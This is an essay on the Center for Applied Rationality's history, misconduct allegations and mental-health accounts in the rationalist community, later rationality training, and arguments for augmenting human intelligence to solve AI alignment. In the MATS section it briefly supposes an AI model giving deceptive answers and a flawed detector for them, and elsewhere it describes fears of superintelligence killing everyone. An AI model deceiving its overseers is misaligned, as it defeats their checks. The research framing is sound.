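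Dill had attended two CFAR workshops and worked or volunteered at three other programmes, including ESPR, the European summer camp for school students, in 2017. Many of CFAR's staff already thought he was sometimes manipulative and often dismissive of ordinary ethical norms, and CFAR later called ignoring this an obvious error. During the camp, Dill invited a student who was under 18 to leave early and join him at Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert. He had persuaded a CFAR employee to ask the camp's director for permission first. Other staff stepped in, but the student had already decided not to go. The student does not believe the invitation harmed them.

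In January 2018, one of Dill's former partners took allegations of abuse to a panel that CFAR had set up to decide who could attend its events. The panel, made up of an employee and two outside volunteers, recommended in April that CFAR not ban Dill, and CFAR's leaders agreed. To protect privacy, the panel's report did not mention the abuse allegations. CFAR later wrote that the report had repeated Dill's descriptions of himself almost word for word, and that its leaders should have noticed. After the Medium posts appeared, CFAR banned him provisionally, disbanded the panel and apologised.

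CFAR knew of no serious harm that Dill had caused through its events, but many people said they had met him at one or trusted him more because he was there. CFAR concluded that it had thought too little about safety and relied too much on its staff's judgement, when it needed procedures that would work even if someone manipulated the staff.

Some staff felt that Dill had persuaded them to ignore their gut reactions to him, even though they taught the inner simulator, a technique for taking such reactions seriously. Ordinary organisations make similar mistakes, so one case is not strong evidence about the techniques. Still, this was an important judgement about someone they knew well, and practice in noticing their reactions did not protect them. Given this history, it is also surprising that Salamon's retrospective left out gjm's hypothesis about individuals who ruin things for everyone.

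### Jessica Taylor's account

Taylor, the MIRI researcher who had credited CFAR with making her more productive, later argued that most of what people considered bad about Leverage Research had also happened around MIRI and CFAR between 2017 and 2019. Leverage was a Bay Area organisation that had developed its own theory of psychology and used it on its members. Taylor made this argument in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, which she wrote in October 2021 after a former Leverage member published an account of that group.

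Taylor described a growing belief in 2017 that human-level AI might arrive within 5 to 15 years. MIRI became secretive and told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on. Taylor wanted to publish an estimate of when such AI would arrive, but people discouraged her, arguing that open discussion could bring it closer and endanger the world. She said that Salamon had once objected to a critic because the critic was leading someone at MIRI to think less of Yudkowsky, which might leave the community without an agreed leader. According to Taylor, Salamon later said she had worried about bias, since the critic encouraged only negative judgements.

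In October 2017, Taylor had a psychotic break that involved psychedelic drugs, and she spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital. She had come to believe that she was evil and could destroy the world with her thoughts. She did not find this surprising after more than a year among people who took seriously the idea that a blog post could be catastrophic. She knew of at least three other people in the immediate social circle who had gone into psychiatric hospitals. She also linked two suicides in the wider community to a group that had split from it.

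Taylor acknowledged that it is hard to attribute these events to MIRI or CFAR, because many of the people involved worked for neither. She also wrote that ordinary companies often harm their employees' mental health, and that she had done some of her best research at MIRI.

Taylor's account started a long argument. A leader of MIRI believed that she was truthfully describing her experiences as she remembered them, but broadly shared another commenter's different recollection of events. Someone who had worked for both MIRI and CFAR, and had not greatly enjoyed either job, was very confident that the psychological harm Leverage had caused was more widespread than any at MIRI or CFAR, and of a different kind. A CFAR employee said that staff did not have to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that they criticised it more often than they praised it. Salamon was relieved that Taylor had begun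 to open a discussion of what had gone wrong.

One commenter put much of the blame on a circle of MIRI critics that Taylor had belonged to, alleging that its members encouraged drug use and extreme distrust of institutions. Another person close to that circle denied that it caused his own breakdown. Nobody could settle these disputes from a few cases in which drugs, lack of sleep, earlier illness and social pressure often overlapped.

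Salamon later said that about 1,800 people had attended CFAR events of four and a half days or longer, and that she knew of two who had a full manic or psychotic episode during the event or soon afterwards. One had tried cannabis at the workshop without the staff's knowledge. Both had had milder episodes, or possible ones, before. She also knew of one such episode among people who had signed up but not yet attended. These numbers are too small to show whether the workshops increased the risk, and she may not have heard about every case. The figures also don't cover most of what Taylor described, which was years of life and work in a community under strain.

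### Groups that turned inward

Four years later, Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* looked at why several groups connected with the community had gone badly wrong. The groups included Leverage, the Zizians (a small group linked to six violent deaths), and a Burning Man camp led by Dill. Brennan, the blogger who had imagined a CFAR devoted to deworming, is a rationalist and knew some of the ten interviewees well.

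Brennan argued that the early essays drew people in by implicitly promising an art of thinking that would solve their problems and give them a part in saving humanity. The people who most needed that promise were often ill, poor or isolated, which made it harder for them to leave a bad group. Groups that spent their time learning to program or building things tended to stay healthy. The worst groups held tense conversations about psychology and each other's feelings that could last ten hours. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are just more interesting to read about than other people and are no more dysfunctional.

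By this rule CFAR should have been in trouble, since psychology was its main subject. Brennan thought that CFAR had sometimes blurred the line between developing classes, managing people and giving therapy, but that it did not seem to have come close to Leverage's problems. CFAR mostly tried new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each. It kept a technique if workshop participants seemed happier and better off, and otherwise dropped it.

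Salamon regretted relying on much the same standard, because it had so little to do with outside problems. She and Brennan may both be right. Dropping techniques that made people miserable probably helped protect participants, but a class could meet that standard without helping anyone with alignment research.

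## Later training built around outside problems

Salamon thought CFAR had rarely found out whether its techniques helped with anything beyond the workshop, and CFAR has since redesigned its workshops, partly to correct this. Raymond Arnold, who works at Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, tried to solve the same problem by building his training around puzzles with known answers. Many new alignment researchers have instead learned by doing a project under a mentor, through programmes such as MATS. The test of each approach is whether learners soon find out, from something outside the group, if their thinking was right.

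### CFAR's new workshops

CFAR held no mainline workshops for nearly three years during the pandemic, and it has scheduled only a few since.

| Date | Place | Length | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2022 (four workshops) | A village near Prague | 4.5 days | Classic techniques and newer ideas |
| 2–5 June 2025 (trial session) | Arbor Summer Camp | About 3 days | About half classic |
| 5–9 November 2025 | California | 4.5 days | About two-thirds classic |
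| 21–25 January 2026 | Near Austin, Texas | 4.5 days | About two-thirds classic |
| 30 September–4 October 2026 | San Francisco Bay Area | 4.5 days | Classic classes and newer ones |

The Prague workshops were free, partly because they were experimental and partly because CFAR wanted participants to feel like collaborators instead of customers. Staff also stopped having people start by listing problems in their lives, known as "bugs", and instead asked them what they wanted and how to move towards it. The list of bugs was back by November 2025. Davis Kingsley (2025) wrote in *2022 Czech Workshops* that participants and staff both learned a lot, but gave no measurements.

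The trial session cost $500, according to Arbor Summer Camp's *CFAR mini-workshop*, and its instructors wanted to treat participants as fellow investigators. Kingsley (2025), in *Experimental Mini-Workshop (June 2025)*, said the session made the staff keen to do more. That September CFAR announced two pilot workshops and asked people to call it "a" Center for Applied Rationality, to avoid looking as if it wanted to be the one central authority on the subject. Readers found the phrase awkward, and CFAR soon agreed that people could say "the" when that was easier.

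The new workshops keep most of the old classes, including the inner simulator, trigger-action plans, goal factoring, double crux and Focusing. They leave out internal double crux, which Salamon now thinks is often harmful. Most of the new material is about what CFAR calls "who-ness". CFAR has no technical definition of the word, but it roughly means the energy and sense of authorship that a person brings to a project. For example, someone halfway through a game of Go has built up hopes and worries about the board, and loses something if a phone call ends the game. There are classes on pride in one's work, making friends, and situations that provoke an oddly strong reaction.

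One of the new classes does have a built-in check. It covers question substitution, Kahneman's term for answering an easier question than the one at hand. Participants noted which easy questions they were using to judge one another, then talked to the people they had judged and found out how far off their judgments were. This feedback came within the hour and from another person, though it concerned a participant's character rather than a problem in the outside world.

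### Who decides whether a habit works

Salamon no longer wants CFAR to recruit for AI safety or ask for sacrifices on the grounds that they might help with AI. Leah, who taught at CFAR for a year, contrasted the new, exploratory approach with the earlier idea of using workshops to turn thoughtful, driven people into possible AI risk researchers.

CFAR replaced its old aim with a rule that nobody should make large sacrifices for it unless they can see, from their own knowledge, that the result is something they care about. Instructors now work very part-time, whereas many used to work more than 60 hours a week. Participants should try a habit because it makes sense to them, and keep it only if they like its effects over the following weeks or months. Salamon compared this to chess, where people learn more from playing the moves that look good to them than from playing a friend's moves, because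 when they lose, their opponent shows them where their own reasoning failed.

The comparison also shows that the rule does little to catch errors. A chess player can feel good about a game and still lose it, but a participant who keeps whatever seems beneficial has no opponent to expose a mistake. A researcher who had learned to silence a justified doubt would probably like the result. The rule should do more to protect people from exploitation by an organisation, which matters a good deal after the events around CFAR before 2020.

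Workshop fees provide another signal from outside the staff, though they measure only whether people want the workshop. A place costs between $2,000 and $5,000, depending on income, and participants can ask for a refund if they decide two weeks later that it wasn't worth it. CFAR lost about $28,400 on the November workshop and expected to lose about $130,600 on the four it hoped to run in 2026. Salamon would rather close CFAR than return to its old fundraising, which relied on donors concerned about AI.

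### What participants and critics reported

CFAR has published no before-and-after measurements for any of these workshops. It surveyed participants at the end of the November workshop, and their favorite activity was "Questing", three and a half hours in which pairs took turns working on whatever they chose while the partner helped. Salamon was relieved that people found it friendly, since similar activities had once left many feeling hurried or attacked.

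*My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop*, which despite its title describes the January 2026 workshop in Austin, contains the most specific report of a benefit. The writer saved at least 20 hours on current research problems by talking them through with instructors during Questing. They thought they could probably have got the same professional advice elsewhere, but doubted they would have asked for it. They found the classes uneven but enjoyed practising cruxes with a partner. They said the trip might still have been a net loss because of the day of flights from Australia.

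CFAR's 2015 study had impressed the same writer, who compared its gain of 0.36 in work satisfaction to antidepressants' effect of about 0.3 over placebo. A reader pointed out that CFAR's study, unlike the antidepressant trials, had no control group. The writer agreed, and suggested comparing CFAR's participants with people who go to an ordinary rationalist gathering. This would be an easier version of the placebo workshop that Keys thought infeasible, although people would still choose which event to attend.

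Another reader asked why CFAR was running the same kind of workshop again when it could try weekly courses, coaching or clearly measurable experiments. Salamon replied that people need about two days to settle in and start talking honestly, and that seven days achieve little more than four and a half. She had also spent hours failing to learn Andrew Critch's techniques from him one-to-one, then learned them in an hour by watching him teach a class. These are reasonable arguments for the format, but she did not address the suggestion of experiments in her reply.

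A harsher critic said that because psychosis is a failure to tell what is real, a good course in telling what is real should protect people prone to it. CFAR instead advises people with a history of mania or psychosis to stay away or ask their psychiatrist first. That caution is sensible, but Salamon came to agree with the critic that a good curriculum would leave people less vulnerable.

Salamon said CFAR's workshops had too few practical tasks that clearly succeed or fail, and she asked readers for ideas. She admires the way people at Burning Man have to repair electronics in the desert while they experiment with their identities. In a list of faults published at the end of 2025, CFAR claimed only "minor progress" on turning participants' attention outward. It still could not say which parts of a workshop produce the changes people report, or whether the rationality skills are the main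 cause.

Salamon thinks the workshops are more than good parties, because alumni seem to have a skill they lacked before. For example, if the lawnmower is broken and the shops are closed, most people decide they cannot mow the lawn, while alumni notice they could try renting one from a gardener. CFAR could test this in an afternoon by giving a few such problems to recent participants and to people on a waiting list, then having someone count the workable ideas without knowing which group they came from.

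The new workshops have improved little on the old ones in outside feedback, except that staff now describe the problem openly and have less reason to hide bad news.

### Arnold's physics puzzles

Arnold still often uses techniques he learned from CFAR, but he disagreed with where it started. In *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* (2023), he described CFAR as starting with the vague goal of training people to think clearly, then taking a step or two towards something it could observe. It could ask whether participants valued the workshop, which gives a quick answer about the wrong thing, or wait to see whether they did something impressive, which takes years and depends on much besides rationality. He decided to start with problems that have definite answers and work towards the vague ones. He also wanted to produce better exercises, which he regarded as more important than the answers to any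 particular set.

His first exercises came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of puzzles that need little mathematics. The procedure was as follows:

1. Choose a puzzle that looks hard enough to teach something.
2. Think until 95 percent confident of the answer, and only then look it up.
3. Work out how one could have solved it better.
4. Judge the session mainly by whether it taught anything new about how to think.

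A typical puzzle of this kind concerns a boat floating in a small pool with a stone on board. If somebody throws the stone into the water and it sinks, does the water level rise, fall or stay the same? It is easy to have a vague feeling about the answer but hard to be sure without finding the exact reason. Suppose the stone has a volume of one litre and weighs 2.5 kilograms. In the boat it pushes aside 2.5 litres of water, enough to support its weight, but on the bottom it pushes aside only one litre, so the level falls.

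The 95 percent target makes the puzzles a more definite test of confidence than anything CFAR classes gave their students. Someone who is right 95 percent of the time has less than a 2 percent chance of getting four or more wrong out of 20, so four mistakes are strong evidence of overconfidence. At about two hours a puzzle, a person could finish 20 in a working week.

Arnold also checked whether he was improving at the puzzles as a whole, and then whether he was getting better at his job. *Feedbackloop-First Rationality*, the index to his series, describes how he practised for the job by making predictions about his own plans. An alignment researcher could do the same by writing down on Monday that an approach has a 70 percent chance of producing a usable result by Friday, and what would make her abandon it. After a few dozen predictions, she would know how far to trust her forecasts.

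Arnold, who writes on LessWrong as Raemon, wanted to teach people to solve confusing problems. Unlike CFAR, he did not set out to help people discover their goals. In *Rationality Research Report* (2024), he said that trying to do this while visibly hoping the goals would involve saving the world from AI had not worked very well. In *Raemon’s Deliberate (“Purposeful?”) Practice Club*, he set the standard that people should be able to tell whether the practice is helping.

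### Results so far

Arnold practised for about a year on physics puzzles, hard science questions and several kinds of game. According to *Skills from a year of Purposeful Rationality Practice*, he most wanted to learn to think of new ways to approach a problem that looks hopeless. He later said he basically never feels stuck on such problems any more, but conceded that this was weak evidence because it is easy to fool oneself.

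Nine people came to a four-day workshop that Arnold tried out in early 2024, and two dropped out before it ended. The average rating was 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant about as worthwhile as whatever they would otherwise have done. The most they would have paid to attend averaged about $800. Arnold had hoped they would find much better plans for the next six months, but nobody made a major change to a long-term plan. Four days may have been too short, since Arnold himself had taken about three weeks to make such a change.

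A research lead at Timaeus, an alignment research group, attended a shorter workshop that October and wrote *Reflections on the Metastrategies Workshop*. One exercise used *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game that people normally solve by fiddling with the pieces. Participants had to plan a complete solution without touching anything, as though each attempt would take weeks of engineering. The research lead tried three levels and realised afterwards that they had made the same mistake each time, ruling out possibilities too early because they felt sure how things worked. They valued the workshop at between $1,000 and $10,000, and guessed that using its methods had already saved them days of work.

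The discovery about ruling out possibilities is a good example of what this training can do. Playing the game revealed that the plans were wrong, and notes made while thinking helped explain why. But a reader asked whether planning in *Baba Is You* resembles planning in life, and said they would be more convinced if participants made progress on big problems they had long been stuck on. Arnold replied that only the first day used toy problems. On the second and third, participants applied the same skills to the large open questions in their lives and to their daily work. The skills are more likely to transfer this way than through puzzles alone, but nobody had measured whether they did, and the research on memory exercises is a reason to doubt it.

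In 2023 Arnold had sketched a trial that could answer the question. A large group would spend months on several unrelated kinds of hard problem, in random order, predicting as they went whether their current approach would work. If the training transferred, people who met a given kind of problem late in the programme would do better at it than those who met it first. A control group would skip the programme. Arnold also considered giving everyone an intelligence test before and after, which would help show whether people had become more intelligent or had learned to use their intelligence better. The trial, which is close to the experiment Yudkowsky asked for in 2009, does not appear to have taken place.

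Some readers thought fast feedback was the wrong priority for alignment. One argued that it suits engineering, where the goal is known, but that early science consists largely of finding the right question. When Darwin boarded the *Beagle*, he assumed that species were fixed, and solving puzzles with known answers would not have led him to doubt it. Somebody in his position may have to stay confused for years, and pressure to show progress could push them to work on a neater but less important question.

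Arnold answered that this was already happening. People were drifting into machine learning projects with quick feedback because they could more easily show there that they were doing something real. He wanted to give them a way to work on the harder problems besides following their curiosity and hoping. He thinks part of the skill is learning to invent checks for vague work. His reply persuasively describes what the field needs, but most of the exercises he has tried begin with a question that someone else has already made precise, so they are better practice for noticing a bad answer than for finding a good question.

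### Research under a mentor

MATS, which began in late 2021 and originally stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, trains people by having them do research. Scholars typically spend about ten weeks on a project with an established researcher, and some continue for several more months. Participants in the MIRI Summer Fellows Program had spent only a few days on open research questions.

Suppose a scholar has built a detector that seems to catch 90 percent of an AI model's deceptive answers. At their weekly meeting, her mentor asks whether the deceptive answers are longer than the honest ones. She repeats the test with answers of equal length, and the detector does little better than guessing. Within a few days she has learned that her conclusion was wrong and what kind of check she had forgotten. The mentor knew from experience to ask about length, but the experiment settled the question,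 and its result didn't depend on whether anyone wanted the detector to work.

A mentor's opinion is less independent when no experiment can settle the matter. Arnold noted that the most respected alignment researchers still disagree about which parts of the problem are hard and even what counts as progress. If a mentor calls a scholar's research direction promising, another expert might have told her to drop it. She may also adopt her mentor's mistakes, much as participants at the AIRCS workshops may have learned to defer to MIRI. Reviewers from outside the programme reduce this risk for work that reaches a journal or conference, but they mostly judge whether a result is sound and new, and seldom whether it will make a very capable AI safer.

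In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes. A little under half replied, and 78 percent of those 72 people were working on alignment. This is a much higher share than CFAR ever reported for its alumni, but the difference is weak evidence about which training is better. MATS selects people who have already decided to try alignment research, and alumni who left the field had less reason to reply. Like CFAR's career counts, the survey also did not compare alumni with similar applicants who were not admitted.

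The stronger argument for mentored research is that skills don't have to transfer from one kind of task to another. Scholars practise designing experiments, looking for other explanations and writing up results, which are the tasks they will do afterwards. CFAR's workshops taught none of these directly, and Arnold's puzzles only loosely resemble them. A scholar can therefore become better at alignment research even if she learns no general lesson about thinking.

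The workshops gave people time to ask questions that a ten-week project leaves little room for. Benya Fallenstein needed to understand why leaving her doctorate felt impossible, and criticism of her mathematics would not have told her. A researcher with a deadline and a mentor's agenda also has little reason to ask whether that agenda is worth pursuing. The researcher can find out within days that a detector fails, but it may take years to learn whether detectors were the right thing to build.

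## From training minds to changing brains

In 2023 Yudkowsky called for a halt to the development of more capable AI and said that humanity should work on making people more intelligent. The main way to do this would be biological augmentation, such as embryo selection, gene editing or brain implants. By then CFAR had been teaching habits of reasoning for eleven years, with little evidence that its students reasoned better about alignment. The dates are consistent with supporters of training turning to biology because training had disappointed them, but don't prove it, so what they wrote about their own reasons matters.

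### An interest older than CFAR

LessWrong readers were already arguing in the site's early days about whether to improve rationality or intelligence first. One post on raising intelligence to reduce existential risk argued that it would be much easier to sell people a pill that made them cleverer, and therefore richer, than to train them in rationality. It claimed that most people hate learning and that anyone of below-average intelligence would struggle with probability theory and logic.

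One reader wanted to start with rationality. They agreed that greater intelligence would have larger effects overall, but expected the effects of better reasoning to be more careful and better targeted, and so more likely to prevent a disaster. Another reader pointed out that smarter people would also be better at dangerous research, but guessed that the benefits would somewhat outweigh this.

Before CFAR had trained anybody, some people therefore doubted that training could work. But they were talking about whole populations, and CFAR only needed to reach a few able people who wanted to learn. A general dislike of learning was thus a weak objection to its plan.

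Yudkowsky himself was not proposing augmentation at that time. In a 2011 interview, the mathematician John Baez told him that LessWrong seemed to be for people who wanted to boost their intelligence, "or at least, their own rationality". Yudkowsky replied that he still thought self-improving AI was the best way to secure a good future. He planned to finish a book on rationality, spend at least a year studying mathematics, and then work on the theory of self-modifying AI until he could build one. He knew he lacked some of the ability he needed. His colleague Marcello had once proved in 30 seconds a result that Yudkowsky had failed to prove in an hour. Yudkowsky planned to address this by doing the mathematical training he had skipped as a gifted child.

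Baez also asked for the key principles of thinking better, and Yudkowsky chose the difference between rationality and rationalisation. Suppose one of two boxes contains a diamond. A rational person weighs the signs that point to each box and concludes that there is, say, a 37 percent chance that the diamond is in box A. A salesman working for the owner of box A first writes down that it contains the diamond and then looks for arguments. His arguments, however good, cannot make his conclusion more likely to be true, because he reached it before he looked at the evidence.

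In 2011 Yudkowsky hoped to teach this lesson in a book. By 2025 he hoped, among other things, that augmented people would be able to notice their own rationalising.

### How MIRI's outlook changed

Yudkowsky's plan in 2011 relied on a small group working out how to build a safe AI before anybody built a dangerous one. He had lost confidence in this plan by 2022, when he posted *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons he expected advanced AI to kill everyone. He thought alignment was possible in principle, and that people could probably build a safe AI if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that really work. Without the textbook, he thought the task was too difficult, and he no longer cared what method anyone used as long as it gave a significant chance that somebody would survive.

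Others at MIRI had also become pessimistic. In an early 2023 interview, reproduced in *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, a podcast host asked Yudkowsky about a remark the host attributed to a MIRI executive: "We've given up hope, but not the fight."

That March, *Time* magazine published Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He wrote that AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its current abilities, and that making superhuman AI safe could easily take at least half as long. He thought a mistake with the first superhuman AI would kill everyone, so people could not learn from it and try again as they usually do.

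In another podcast, recorded the day after the article came out, he said he hoped enhancing human intelligence would work, although he doubted there was time for genetically engineered children to grow up. He called it a "Hail Mary", a desperate long shot. He also suggested putting people in brain scanners and switching on a light whenever they reasoned backwards from a conclusion they wanted to be true, so they would learn to do it less.

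The scanner would train people by giving them immediate feedback on their thinking. Yudkowsky had complained in 2009 that rationality lacked such feedback. So in 2023 he still thought people might learn to rationalise less if somebody found a way to show them when they were doing it.

He also came to rely more on politics. In a LessWrong comment, collected in *All of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Comments + Replies*, he wrote that he was still not very hopeful about policy, but that there was "just nothing else left". Another user, Martin Randall, noted that MIRI's strategy update for 2020 had not mentioned AI policy.

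A later comment in the collection reproduces Yudkowsky's list of the three most important projects in the world. The first was to prevent anyone from creating superintelligence in the near and medium term, the second to augment the intelligence of adults, and the third to "build superbabies". He also wrote that somebody should fund a particular intelligence-enhancement project involving experiments on primates. The user niplav replied that MIRI had held about $19.8 million in assets at the end of 2023 and might be able to pay for the experiments itself.

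### Why a century of research might not be enough

Yudkowsky and Soares gave their fullest case for augmentation in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think alignment is solvable, but that people are not yet smart enough for their confidence in a solution to be good evidence that it works.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's researchers to alchemists. A nuclear physicist can turn lead into gold by knocking particles out of lead atoms, and knowing how to do this should feel different from merely thinking that one knows. But the alchemists could not tell the difference, and were wrong again and again. Their failed experiments did the world little harm, but Yudkowsky and Soares believe that a failed attempt to align a superintelligence would kill everyone.

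More time would not necessarily solve the problem. *Upgrading the AI Safety Community*, a LessWrong dialogue from late 2023, quotes Yudkowsky's guess that unaugmented researchers, given a hundred years to work, would choose a plausible-sounding but wrong solution and kill everyone at the end of the century.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose one proposal in a hundred would work, and researchers approve 90 percent of the proposals that would work and 10 percent of those that would not. For every 1,000 proposals, they will approve 9 good ones and 99 bad ones, so an approved proposal has only about an 8 percent chance of working. Giving the researchers a century would let them consider more proposals but would not improve those odds. The next table shows what would improve them.

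| | Bad proposals approved | Chance that an approved proposal works |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers as they are | 10% | 8% |
| Researchers who make a fifth fewer of these mistakes | 8% | 10% |
| Two reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated | 1% | 45% |
| Researchers who almost never make these mistakes | 0.1% | 90% |

A fifth is roughly the improvement that Sellier and her colleagues found in their motor-racing case. That would be valuable in most jobs, but here it barely matters. The example also understates what the researchers could do, since they would probably spend some of the century improving their methods. A second reviewer would help a great deal, but only if the reviewers had different blind spots, and people who have read the same essays and work in the same small field probably share theirs.

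Yudkowsky and Soares want people who almost never make such mistakes. They cite Einstein as evidence that this is possible, because he worked out general relativity from faint hints, long before anyone could test it with clocks in orbit. They think that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice and correct for dozens of flaws in their own thinking, such as rationalising or favouring evidence for their own view. These people would still make plenty of mistakes, but would not be systematically overconfident on unfamiliar problems.

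In a LessWrong comment, Yudkowsky summed up his message to humanity as "back off and augment". When the MIRI researcher Vanessa Kosoy asked how augmented people would solve alignment, he answered that any group that still needed his hints should wait and augment further.

### The missing premise about training

Set out in full, the argument for augmentation needs five premises:

1. **Few retries.** People will not get many chances to learn from a failed attempt to align a very capable AI.
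2. **Unreliable judgement.** Today's researchers cannot reliably tell a real solution from one that only sounds right.
3. **Limits of training.** No form of teaching would make them reliable enough.
4. **Benefits of intelligence.** People with much greater intelligence could become reliable enough.
5. **Time.** There will be enough time to augment people and for them to do the work.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for all of these except the limits of training, which they do not discuss. They blame scientists' mistakes on humans being "insufficiently savvy, careful, and self-aware". A course in rationality is supposed to correct these faults, so a reader could accept the rest of their argument and conclude that researchers needed a better course.

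CFAR's record could have been part of the argument here, but it would have supported the premise only weakly, because CFAR never found out whether its participants judged hard questions more accurately. The trials by other psychologists are more useful evidence, because they found gains far smaller than Yudkowsky and Soares want, mostly on problems with known answers. The premise is therefore plausible, but it does not follow from CFAR's failure to solve the problem, because a badly tested course is weak evidence of what the best possible course could do.

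### Rationality as "mental software"

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who came to MIRI through the Summer Fellows Program of 2015, discusses training alongside biology in his *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024). He wants to create many people whose intelligence is seven standard deviations above average. That is 105 points above average on the usual IQ scale, which would occur in about one in a trillion people in the existing population. He thinks making AI safe will require solving philosophical problems that people alive today cannot solve in the few decades available.

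He includes methods of thinking, which he calls "mental software", among the ways to reach this goal. His examples are mathematical proof and the habits of noticing when one is rationalising and investigating boundaries. He lists them alongside physical tools, such as the printing press, and "social software", such as the culture of a good research group. CFAR had made no such claim for its techniques.

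One basic problem with all such methods, according to Benson-Tilsen, is that nobody can see or fully understand human thinking. A thinker cannot show a colleague a faulty step of thought the way a programmer can show a faulty line of code, so people find it hard to share a method, reproduce it or fix it. Whether a method works also depends on things about the user that its inventor did not control. People get poor feedback on some important kinds of thinking, so their blind spots last a long time. The surrounding culture may also work against a method, which limits how quickly it spreads and how long people keep using it.

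Much of this agrees with Salamon's account of CFAR, whose teaching Benson-Tilsen knew firsthand. None of the other advocates comes as close to connecting the problems with training to the case for biology. But he does not mention CFAR, and he presents the problems as general ones that philosophers had also failed to overcome.

Biology appeals to Benson-Tilsen partly because it may avoid the need to understand thinking. A teacher has to work out what good thinkers do and then pass it on, whereas a geneticist can compare the DNA of many people with their test scores and find out which variants go with higher scores, without knowing what those variants do in the brain. According to Benson-Tilsen, scores based on DNA already explain more than 12 percent of the variation in IQ, a correlation of about 0.35. He admits that IQ is a very imperfect measure of the ability to solve problems. He also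 repeatedly tells readers that he made up the numbers in the table comparing his methods.

He dismisses commercial brain training, good sleep and systems for memorising things as "weaksauce". He has nothing against sleeping well, but he does not expect it to produce geniuses. The disappointing trials of memory exercises support his view of brain training, but they are little evidence about noticing rationalisation, which is a different kind of skill.

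### Whether cleverer people would judge better

Stanovich's findings are a serious problem for the premise that much greater intelligence would make people reliable. Yudkowsky worries most about people's tendency to favour their own side, which is the fault that higher intelligence seems least likely to cure.

A correlation gives a rough forecast of how much difference more intelligence would make. If intelligence and a test of reasoning have a correlation of 0.2, someone who is three standard deviations higher in intelligence should score about 0.6 higher on the test. On Stanovich's figures, an increase of three standard deviations, or 45 IQ points, would go with these gains:

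| Kind of reasoning | Correlation with intelligence | Expected gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a tempting quick answer | 0.4 to 0.5 | 1.2 to 1.5 |
| Reasoning with Bayes's theorem | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.15 to 0.6 |
| Weighing evidence against one's own side | Near zero | Near zero |

These forecasts may be somewhat too low, because short tests are noisy. They also depend on two assumptions: that raising intelligence would cause the gains, and that the pattern continues far beyond the people psychologists have tested. People beyond Einstein's level might reason in ways that nobody can predict from a sample of students, so there is little evidence for the claim about their self-knowledge.

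A commenter on *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* similarly objected that humanity was in trouble because its intelligence had outpaced its wisdom. Someone replied that Yudkowsky used "intelligence" in a broad sense that included wisdom, and had suggested finding and disabling whatever in the brain makes people rationalise. Disabling it would answer the objection, but that is a different project from raising IQ, and no one yet knows how to do it.

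Benson-Tilsen also defines intelligence broadly. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026; HIA stands for human intelligence amplification), he includes good judgement, wisdom, creativity and empathy, but not kindness or conscientiousness. He concedes that people can only raise what they can measure, which in practice means IQ, and that this could distort the result. CFAR had a similar problem with its surveys.

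He had replied to the objection about wisdom in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025), published under his online name. He argued that wisdom and judgement are difficult mental tasks, so more brainpower should help with them too. He added that even good values depend on understanding the world, which takes work. This reply is reasonable for people who sincerely want the right answer. But Stanovich's result concerns people who already lean towards one side, and extra ability may just give them better arguments for it.

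Benson-Tilsen accepts that very clever people can deceive themselves, but he thinks they do it less when a danger is near and concrete. If someone approaches you with a needle just used on a person with HIV, you will pull away at once. You cannot see the virus, but you know enough about infection for the danger to feel real. He similarly expects that people who understood AI better would find its dangers harder to ignore.

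The example is persuasive about danger in general but less helpful for choosing between proposals for making AI safe. A researcher may be vividly aware that a mistake would be fatal and still be too fond of her own proposal. Einstein, the supplement's main example, had an exceptional mind and produced general relativity, but he also spent much of his last thirty years attached to a unified theory of physics that did not succeed.

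### More clever people on both sides

If augmentation were widely available, many of the people who benefited might build dangerous AI instead of preventing it. *HIA and X-risk part 2* sets out this objection in detail, although Benson-Tilsen does not accept all of it. Extra intelligence should help most where progress depends on difficult new ideas. That includes alignment, but also basic research on more capable AI, which far more people work on. Persuading governments to regulate AI depends more on patient explanation, which augmentation would speed up less. Faster alignment work might not be enough, because even a safe AI would require advances that could help somebody build an unsafe one.

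Restricting augmentation to people with good intentions would avoid some of this, but Benson-Tilsen thinks it would be unethical and largely impractical. His main reply is that a society that steers its cleverest people into dangerous work already has a serious problem and will need a lot of brainpower to fix it. He also thinks that sufficiently clever AI researchers would see the danger themselves, and that others would find it harder to continue if obviously cleverer people kept telling them to stop.

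He also argues that making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk from AI, because making them less intelligent would not, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the safest one. Philosophers call this a reversal test. Opponents must explain why the present level should be best, but the test cannot show how large the benefit is, or whether a rapid change would be as safe as a slow one. A reader in the early LessWrong debate had already pointed out that human habits may depend on roughly the present level of intelligence, in which case it would not be a coincidence if a change did harm.

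### The same slow feedback

Augmented researchers would still have to work on machines that nobody had built. If CFAR's students could not learn from the results of their decisions about alignment, neither could more intelligent people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that exceptional thinkers need less feedback, as Einstein did. Benson-Tilsen adds that the lack of feedback is why intelligence matters so much. People can do without deep understanding when they can try everything and see what works, but they have to solve a problem by thinking if it allows only one attempt.

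Einstein did have some feedback, however. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory, and general relativity accounted for the difference. Many other physicists have had beautiful theories that turned out to be false, and hardly anyone remembers them. Alignment researchers would have to know whose judgement to trust before the evidence settled the question, which is harder than picking out the reliable people afterwards.

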